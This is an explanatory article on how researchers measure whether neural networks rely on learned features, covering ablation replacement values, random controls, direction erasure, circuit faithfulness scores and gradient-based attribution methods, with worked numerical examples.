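# How neural networks come to rely on learned features

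## What does it mean for a neural network to rely on a feature?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. In the process, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which track recognisable properties of the input, such as whether a picture contains a vertical edge or whether a sentence is in French. Researchers call these tracked properties features. A trained network has many features but relies on only some, meaning that its outputs depend on them.

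### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation on that input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The activations of a layer with $d$ units form a list of $d$ numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a $d$-dimensional "activation space".

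Whatever the network has learned is in the weights. A supervised learning problem, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out, has three ingredients: a distribution over pairs of inputs and correct answers, a loss function that scores how wrong a prediction is, and a class of candidate functions. For a network, each setting of the weights picks out one function from the class. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The training program works out, for every weight $w$, how fast the loss $L$ would rise if $w$ grew slightly, and then moves $w$ a small step the other way:

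$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update over many batches of examples, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of $d$ numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

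$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component added and test what happens when that contribution changes. The readout, a last set of weights, turns the final state of the stream into one score for every possible next token. Each score is the dot product of that state with the token's list of weights, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

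### Features as directions

If $\phi$ is a unit vector with $d$ entries, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how far the activations $h$ lie along the direction $\phi$. Units in the next layer also compute dot products, so they can compute this value in a single step. That is one reason to look for features in directions rather than in single units. Another is that single units often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have units (the superposition hypothesis).

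The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that features are directions. The weak form is that some features are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are, in which case we could write the whole activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$.

Much evidence supports the weak form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list linear directions for many features, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and grammatical plurals. The survey also lists counterexamples to the strong form. For example, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so the strong form is false if taken literally. A few such counterexamples don't refute a softer wording, like the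 "all or the vast majority" of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), but nobody has catalogued enough features to settle whether it is true.

The weak form has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". Their remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello shows why. Linear classifiers trained to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. Redefining the feature as whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent raised accuracy to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

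Barez and colleagues go further, defining "feature" so that a direction counts as one only if it affects behaviour. That is a reasonable standard for a finished explanation, but it settles by definition whether a network relies on its features. It is safer to let "feature" mean the represented property and leave open whether anything depends on it.

### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that a language model "has a feature for French" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

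It could mean that the property is decodable, so that a simple classifier can use the network's activations to tell French texts from the rest. Decodability depends on the classifier as well as the network, because a flexible classifier may extract what a linear one misses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) therefore defines it relative to a family of classifiers and an error tolerance. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as an example. Its output contains the information needed to identify an object, but in a format that takes a lot of further processing to read.

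It could mean that the feature is active on the current input, so that the activations lie far along the French direction. A model can have a perfectly decodable French direction and still have activations near zero along it when processing an English recipe. But a strong signal isn't necessarily an important one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network did this perfectly on new data, yet in the last layer before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the complicated one for around 5%.

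In the third, causal sense, a network relies on a feature if changing the feature while keeping the input fixed changes the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (from input to activations) from its use (from activations to output). A classifier trained on activations gives evidence only about formation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, some activations held the count without affecting the answer, while others flipped the answer even though classifiers recovered little of the count from them. Even a clear causal effect doesn't show what computation a component performs, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

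Finally, saying that a model relies on a feature could mean that the model cannot produce its output without it. A feature can affect the output without being necessary in this sense. Suppose a toy network outputs the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and both are 3. Raising $a$ to 5 changes the output to 5, so $a$ has an effect. But setting $a$ to 0 leaves the output at 3, because $b$ is still 3. "Without" could also refer either to this network with the feature removed or to a new network that never had access to it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) stresses this difference, arguing that comparing a model with one refitted after deleting a variable describes the fitting procedure rather than either model.

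### Reliance, and an example with two inputs

A network relies on a feature to the extent that its output, on a given task and set of inputs, depends causally on that feature. Without a specified task and inputs, a claim about reliance has no definite truth value. For example, a direction representing French might determine the next word of a letter but have no effect on a sum. The claim should also include the replacement value used in the test, because testing for dependence means replacing the feature's value with another, and the result varies with the value chosen.

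Fisher and colleagues defined reliance precisely for input variables. They scramble one variable by giving each example another example's value, then divide the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. One can also take the difference between the losses, which is more convenient when the original loss is zero, as in the case below.

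Consider a network with a single linear unit that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. In every training example, the two inputs are equal and the target is their common value $x$, so any weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Scrambling $x_1$ replaces it with a value $x'$ from another example, so the error is $w_1(x' - x)$. If the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $2 w_1^2 \sigma^2$. Scrambling $x_2$ instead gives $2 w_2^2 \sigma^2$.

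| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Training loss | Output when $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 10$ | Loss added by scrambling $x_1$ | Loss added by scrambling $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | $2\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 10 | 0 | $2\sigma^2$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 7 | $0.5\sigma^2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ |
| (3, −2) | 0 | −8 | $18\sigma^2$ | $8\sigma^2$ |

All four networks make no errors on the training data, and they would make none on new data in which the inputs still agreed. Performance on the training data therefore cannot show how the networks differ in what they rely on, but their outputs differ once the inputs disagree. Even in this example, the measured effect of removing an input depends on what replaces it. Replacing $x_1$ with its average instead of scrambling it halves the first network's added loss, to $\sigma^2$.

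Which of these networks training produces depends on the initial weights. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent gives both weights the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. The data determine only their final sum. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), and weights that start at (0.9, −0.1) end at (1, 0).

Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each area, they found models that did equally well on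 the standard test but differently on tests built to probe particular behaviours. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trained three models that gave identical answers on most of the data but relied on different visual clues.

### Two meanings of "repeated use"

During training, a feature can grow stronger the more the network uses it. When a feature helps lower the loss, the updates tend to strengthen the weights that carry it, and the next update starts from those updated weights.

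Once a network is trained, "repeated use" means only that the network uses the same feature for many inputs and tasks. For example, a direction that represents French might help it choose an article in one text and a spelling in another. This use doesn't strengthen the feature, because running the network computes activations from the weights without changing the weights. When a chatbot adapts to its user within a conversation, it is normally because the earlier messages are still part of its input.

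*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys deliberate exceptions, methods that write information back into a system after deployment. One of them, TTT-E2E, updates parts of a language model by next-token prediction while the model processes a long text. Use can strengthen a feature in such systems, but only because training has resumed.

### Tools for looking inside

In the two-input network, one can read reliance directly from the weights. In a deep network, the effect of any one weight depends on everything downstream of it, so researchers use indirect methods.

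A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value and measures how the output changes. Activation patching is similar, but the replacement is the component's activation on a different input.

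Attribution methods estimate how much an input or a component contributed to an output, often from gradients. They take little compute, since one backward pass through the network can score every component at once, but the scores only approximate the effect an intervention would have.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the original network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It finds candidate features without anyone having to name them beforehand, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may not causally affect the original network's behaviour.

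## How is reliance measured by removing a feature?

Ablation is like scrambling an input, but it is done inside the network. The procedure is simple, but the result depends heavily on a few choices, most of all the replacement value.

### The steps of an ablation

The researcher first chooses what to ablate. This may be a single unit, a whole MLP or an attention head. An attention module contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add to the residual stream. The researcher may also ablate an edge, meaning the input that one component receives from another. Ablating an edge changes what that one recipient gets from the sending component, while other recipients still get the original value.

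For a feature, the natural component is a direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 and $h$ is the network's state at some layer, subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $d$ removes it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is 2, so $h' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $h'$ with $d$ is zero, and the part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$ is unchanged.

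Next come the replacement value, the inputs and the outcome measure. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the result as an "ablation loss gap":

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M), \qquad P(\tilde M) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(\tilde M(X), M(X)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $A$ the component, $M^{\setminus A}$ the network with $A$ ablated, and $D$ the distribution of inputs for the task. The loss $L$ compares the ablated network's output with the original network's output, not with the correct answer. Some components may reduce accuracy on one task while improving it on others, so ablating them can make the network more accurate on the first task. Someone scoring against correct answers would then dismiss these components, even though they affect the network's output. Correct answers are still the right comparison for measuring how much a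 component contributes to performance.

In language models, removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the readout then inflates the scores of all tokens together. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, therefore measures the margin, which is the predicted token's score minus that of its strongest competitor, so that any shift common to all tokens cancels out. This choice changed the sign of the result for GPT-2, where the ratio of the observed effect to the predicted one was negative when calculated from raw scores.

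The last step is to repeat the whole procedure on a control, usually a random set of components of the same size and type.

### What to put in the component's place

A network normally has no value that means "nothing here", so a researcher who removes a component has to choose a value to replace its output. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over the task's inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

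Suppose a unit takes the values 9, 10 and 11 equally often. The correct output is the unit's value minus 10, and the rest of the network computes this exactly, so the loss before ablation is zero.

| Replacement | Output where −1, 0 and 1 are correct | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | always −10 | (81 + 100 + 121) / 3 = 100.7 |
| Independent resample | −1, 0 or 1 at random | 1.33 |
| Mean (10) | always 0 | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 |
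| Optimal constant (also 10) | always 0 | 0.67 |

For any constant $c$, the error is $\tfrac{2}{3} + (c - 10)^2$. The first term is the variance of the unit. It comes from losing the information about which of the three values applies, and it is the same for every constant. The second term is the error added by choosing a constant other than the unit's mean, 10. With zero, this term is 100, so nearly all of the 100.7 measures how the network handles a number that the unit never produces.

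Resampling inserts only values the feature normally takes, but the network uses the random value as if it were the correct one. The resulting error is twice the variance, half from missing information and half from false information. Scrambling and averaging differed by the same factor of two in the two-input network. The 0.67 for the mean measures only the missing information.

The mean is the best constant here because the rest of the network is linear and the loss is squared error. Without these conditions, it may not be. Suppose a unit takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the network outputs the square of that value. The output is always 1, so it doesn't depend on which of the two values the unit takes. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, which changes the output to 0 and gives a measured error of 1. Setting the unit to 1 instead gives no error.

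### The case for the optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They take "without" to mean that the component's replacement carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all satisfy that condition but can give very different results.

Li and Janson explain the difference by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat one input as another or put it into a state that no training input produced. For example, a classifier might have two equally likely inputs and depend entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component carries no signal, the sensible output is 50% for each label, with a log loss of about 0.69. If the component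 instead carries the value for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Both replacements delete the same information, so the additional loss in the second case comes from spoofing.

The optimal constant minimises the loss on the task's inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(X, a), M(X)\big)$$

where $M_A(X, a)$ is the network's output on $X$ with the component set to $a$. The proof that no uninformative replacement does better is short. Every fixed value has an expected loss at least as high as that of $a^*$, by definition. A random value chosen independently of the input amounts to a lottery over fixed values, so its expected loss is an average of numbers that are all at least that high. Any excess over the optimal gap must therefore come from spoofing, because the optimal constant gives away no more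 about the input than the others do. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights alone.

They tested all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, even the gap under mean ablation was about three times as large as the loss of information could account for.

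The order of the components also changed with the method. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. That keeps the replacement plausible, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for each task. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

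The second experiment tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, on prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier work had corrupted the subject's tokens with random noise, then restored one block of layers at a time to see which blocks recovered the answer. Under noise, many blocks each seemed to contribute a little. When an optimal constant replaced the noise, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no block of five attention layers at that token had recovered more than 20.2% under noise. The average recovery for blocks centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

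Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since a component that always carries precise information may have no value that later layers treat as "unknown". They also concede that searching for the least harmful constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But evidence from 2026 suggests that alternative routes to an answer are fairly common. Oskin searched twice, from different starting points, for a small set of components able to produce a given prediction, and a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common.

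The optimal constant also depends on the inputs. If the example unit equaled 9 on every input in the task, the best constant would be 9 and the gap would be zero, but setting the unit to 0 would still ruin the output. Mean and optimal ablation measure reliance on what varies across the chosen inputs, while zero ablation also removes what stays the same. A researcher may want either measurement, but a low score on one doesn't imply a low score on the other.

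Sometimes the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each when ablating units selected for their response to grammar. In five model families whose mean activations were close to zero, the correlation between the two sets of losses was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose means were often well away from zero, it was 0.541. Checking a component's average activation is therefore an easy way to predict whether the two methods will disagree. Running both is better, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

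### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes a set of components and checks whether the behaviour breaks. A sufficiency test keeps the set, removes everything else, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If either of two heads can supply an answer alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse is true if the answer requires both.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, treat the network as a web of connections from input to output. A set of edges sufficient for a behaviour contains a complete path through the circuit, while a set whose removal destroys the behaviour forms a cut across it. They searched the 11,611 edges of GPT-2 small for a small cut that would make the model produce less toxic text. The search selected 12 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation, with broadly similar effects.

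The replacement value tends to matter more in a sufficiency test than in a necessity test, because a sufficiency test replaces nearly everything. Oskin ran both tests on a network with GPT-2 small's design, using the components that contributed most to each prediction. Replacing those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest with zeros preserved the prediction in 33% of cases, compared with 5% for means and 3% for resampled values.

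The high figure for zeros is misleading because most of what the network writes at a given position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing everything outside the set removes these negative contributions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one comparison set of attention heads retained about 70% of the full model's accuracy when zeros replaced the other heads, yet zeroing that set reduced accuracy by only about 6%.

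An empty set of components can also pass a sufficiency test. In 12% of Oskin's cases, the model gave the same prediction with every component at that position zeroed, because the token's initial encoding was enough. Oskin excluded these cases. For the rest, a search found sets of components that reproduced the prediction with everything else at that position zeroed. These sets had a median of eight components, out of 46,080. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction in 115 attempts, and the eight largest contributors did so 7% of the time.

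### Why a random control is needed

Any large enough disturbance damages a network, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret without knowing how much a random disturbance of the same kind would cause. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected attention heads from the language model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and 36.3% when they were replaced with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by only about 6%, so the selected heads clearly mattered more to the score. In the study of grammar units, the gap was much smaller. Mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88% on average for the selected units and 5.82% for random units. Without the random control, a reader would think the effect specific to the selected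 units was nearly four times as large as it was.

The control has to match the removed components in type and layer as well as number, because five attention heads make up far more of the network than five units do, and late layers may be more or less sensitive to removal than early ones. When directions are removed, the control should have the same number of dimensions and, ideally, carry a similar amount of variation.

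A single random set may do well or badly by chance, so it is better to draw many. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this into a formal test. The researcher samples random circuits, counts how often the candidate does better, and uses that count to test the hypothesis that the candidate is worse than, say, 90% of them. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the candidate is better than a chosen fraction of random circuits.

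### Removing a direction may not remove the feature

Subtracting $(h \cdot d)d$ guarantees that the state no longer varies along $d$, but the feature may still be stored in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores a binary feature $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a newly trained one reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The removal doesn't show whether the network needs $y$, because accuracy collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second.

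Real networks behaved like the example. Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba networks to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe matched the original accuracy in every case checked. In one transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, removing the direction reduced the network's task accuracy by almost a third, but probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after.

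Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Earlier researchers devised this method, known as iterative nullspace projection. Ablating the whole subspace spanned by these directions then tests whether the network still works without any linearly decodable trace of the feature.

Erasing the subspace instead of a single direction reversed many conclusions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance, which would normally count as evidence that the networks hardly used the feature. Erasing the subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of that accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of equal size eliminated at most 3.9%.

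On the bracket task, the control showed that the method stops working when it removes too many of a layer's dimensions. The procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions caused a loss of 31 to 64%. The comparison was much clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% to the erasure and 4% to the control.

Removing a feature can also show that a network does not rely on it. In one Mamba network, erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy but did not hurt the network's performance, so the network did not need the linearly decodable information at that layer. A nonlinear trace could have survived, since the method removes only what linear probes can find.

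### How far circuit scores depend on the method

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. For indirect object identification, a common score compares the gap between the right and wrong names:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

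where $F$ stands for the token scores with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $M$ for those of the full model. A score of 100% means that the circuit separates the names exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or edges, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit being studied or on the rest of the network. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

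They then rescored the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, for which its discoverers had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specified. Depending on the combination of methods, the score ranged from below zero, where the circuit favours the wrong name, to above 100%. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis, with specified edges at specified positions, had a median well above 100%. A circuit with such a score is also unfaithful, because it separates the names more strongly than the full model does.

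The percentage even depended on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher percentage for the real circuit when they averaged last, and the percentages varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

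Which edges belong to a circuit seems to depend on the ablation method, rather than there being one true circuit that some methods measure badly. An example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes at each position the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is identical for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an exact copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, but it appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

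Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth and concluded that three automatic search methods, which rely on resampling, were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the name task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation tests only how the model chooses the name, given that it will output one. Interpreting a faithfulness score therefore requires knowing which ablation produced it, and comparing scores from different ablations is uninformative.

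### Removal with and without retraining

None of these tests changes the weights, so their results apply to one trained network. Other studies remove a feature and then train again.

The two-input network shows that a network can rely entirely on a feature the task doesn't require. With weights (1, 0), it uses only $x_1$, but a new network trained without $x_1$ would learn to put all its weight on $x_2$ and make no errors.

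Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, recommend retraining for choosing the measurements that help to tell gamma rays from other particles. They define the importance of a measurement $f_j$ as

$$\Delta Q_j = Q_{\text{baseline}} - Q_{\setminus f_j}$$

where $Q$ is a score for how well the classifier separates the two, and the second term comes from a classifier trained without $f_j$. The new classifier never meets the unnatural combinations of values that scrambling creates. One measurement, the density of the light in an image, proved replaceable because it is calculated from the image's brightness, width and length, which remained available.

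Their results also depended on the learning method. With data from several telescopes, leaving out the width of the image lowered $Q$ by 1.44 points for a random forest but by only 0.13 for another kind of tree-based classifier. So if a model can be retrained successfully without a feature, the task can be done without it, but a failure doesn't show that every possible model needs the feature, because it may be due to the learning method.

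Those are input features, which a researcher can withhold. An internal feature is harder to exclude, because training may rebuild it elsewhere in the network. One approach is to hold the feature at zero during further training. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a model that had picked up an unwanted behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Setting four associated sparse-autoencoder features to zero in the finished model left the behaviour's rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%.

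The first result shows that the behaviour can occur without those four features, perhaps because other components compensated. The second is harder to interpret because fine-tuning also changed the weights. Attributing the result to the clamping would require a comparison with the same fine-tuning without clamping.

Retraining could in principle also solve the problem of the replacement value. Li and Janson note that a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information. But dropout also tends to spread the network's computation over many components, so the ablation would accurately measure reliance in a network that works differently from the one under study.

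*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a simple network with one easy feature and one harder one, that retraining after deleting an arbitrarily small part of the training data can produce a feature the original network never learned. A retrained network that performs well without a feature may therefore be using something the original did not use.

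## How well do gradients and attributions estimate reliance?

Ablation and patching measure effects directly, but each run covers one component on one prompt. Patching all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 15,600 runs. Patching every neuron would take many more. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, with tens of thousands of neurons per layer. Components also interact, and testing every combination of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026).

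Attribution methods replace most of these runs with gradient calculations. The backward pass that computes the gradient of the loss during training can also compute how fast any output score would change with each activation, so one pass covers every component. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and removing a component is usually a large change.

### Attribution patching

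Let $M(a)$ be an output score, such as the right name's score minus the wrong name's, as a function of one component's activation $a$. Patching changes $a$ to $a + \delta$, so the true effect is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching treats $M$ as a straight line, which makes the estimate the activation difference times the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

A researcher runs the network on both inputs to get $\delta$ for every component, then makes one backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out what the straight line omits:

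$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The last term, $\Phi$, contains all the higher-order terms.

For the linear unit with two inputs, both extra terms are zero and the estimate is exact. If instead $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $2 \times 2 = 4$. The missing 4 is the curvature term.

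### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient estimate can be wrong even when the curvature at the starting point is zero. For example, $f(h) = \min(h, 1)$ rises with $h$ up to 1 and is flat after that. If $h = 2$ and the baseline is 0, removing $h$ changes the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $h = 2$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, and the second derivative there is also zero. For patching in the other direction, from 0 to 2, the gradient estimate is 2, but the true change is 1.

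Attention can saturate in a similar way. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the head's input barely alter that weight, even if the model would fail without it. A low gradient is therefore weak evidence that a signal doesn't matter.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

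$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true effect, 1. In practice, a program averages the slope at a limited number of points.

The method also has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

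$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends. But completeness fixes only the total. In the two functions below, both inputs equal 1 and the baseline sets both to 0.

| Function | Attribution to each input | Output lost by removing one input | Output lost by removing both |
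|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The two functions have identical attributions, even though the first needs both inputs and the second needs only one. An attribution can therefore be correct by its own definition without showing whether a component is necessary.

The result also depends on the path and on the baseline, which is like the replacement value in an ablation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out the straight path, but that each set restricts in advance which kinds of attribution and path are allowed.

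### Applying the method inside a network

If a researcher moves only one component's activation along the path, completeness guarantees that, with enough steps, the attribution equals the patching effect. However, this requires several passes for every component, which takes more computation than patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that a ten-step version takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

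Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) limits computation by varying the whole input instead. It runs a backward pass at each of several points on the line between the encodings of the original and altered prompts. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component's input. The number of passes depends on the number of points and does not grow with the number of edges.

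*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows why the averaging matters, and that a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still be unfaithful. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, plain edge attribution patching selected a circuit of about 250 edges that overlapped heavily with the one found by real patching, even more than the EAP-IG circuit did. But its faithfulness was poor, while the other two circuits did well, probably because it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP. On the name task, a plain attribution circuit contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%.

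### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes the slopes it uses. Its method, relevance patching, multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output score backward through the layers while keeping its total as constant as possible.

The coefficients come from a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including attention weights and the denominators of the rescaling steps. Some activation functions multiply $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$. The method holds this factor fixed too, so the slope becomes the output divided by the input. When two varying signals are multiplied, each gets half the credit.

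The same idea works for the saturated unit. At $h = 2$ the output is 1, so the modified slope is 0.5. Setting $h$ to zero changes it by −2, and multiplying this by the slope gives the correct effect of −1. But if the patch moves $h$ from 2 to 1, the output doesn't change. The ordinary gradient correctly gives an estimate of zero, while the modified slope gives −0.5. The modified slope is therefore exact here when the patch sets $h$ to zero, but it may be wrong for other values.

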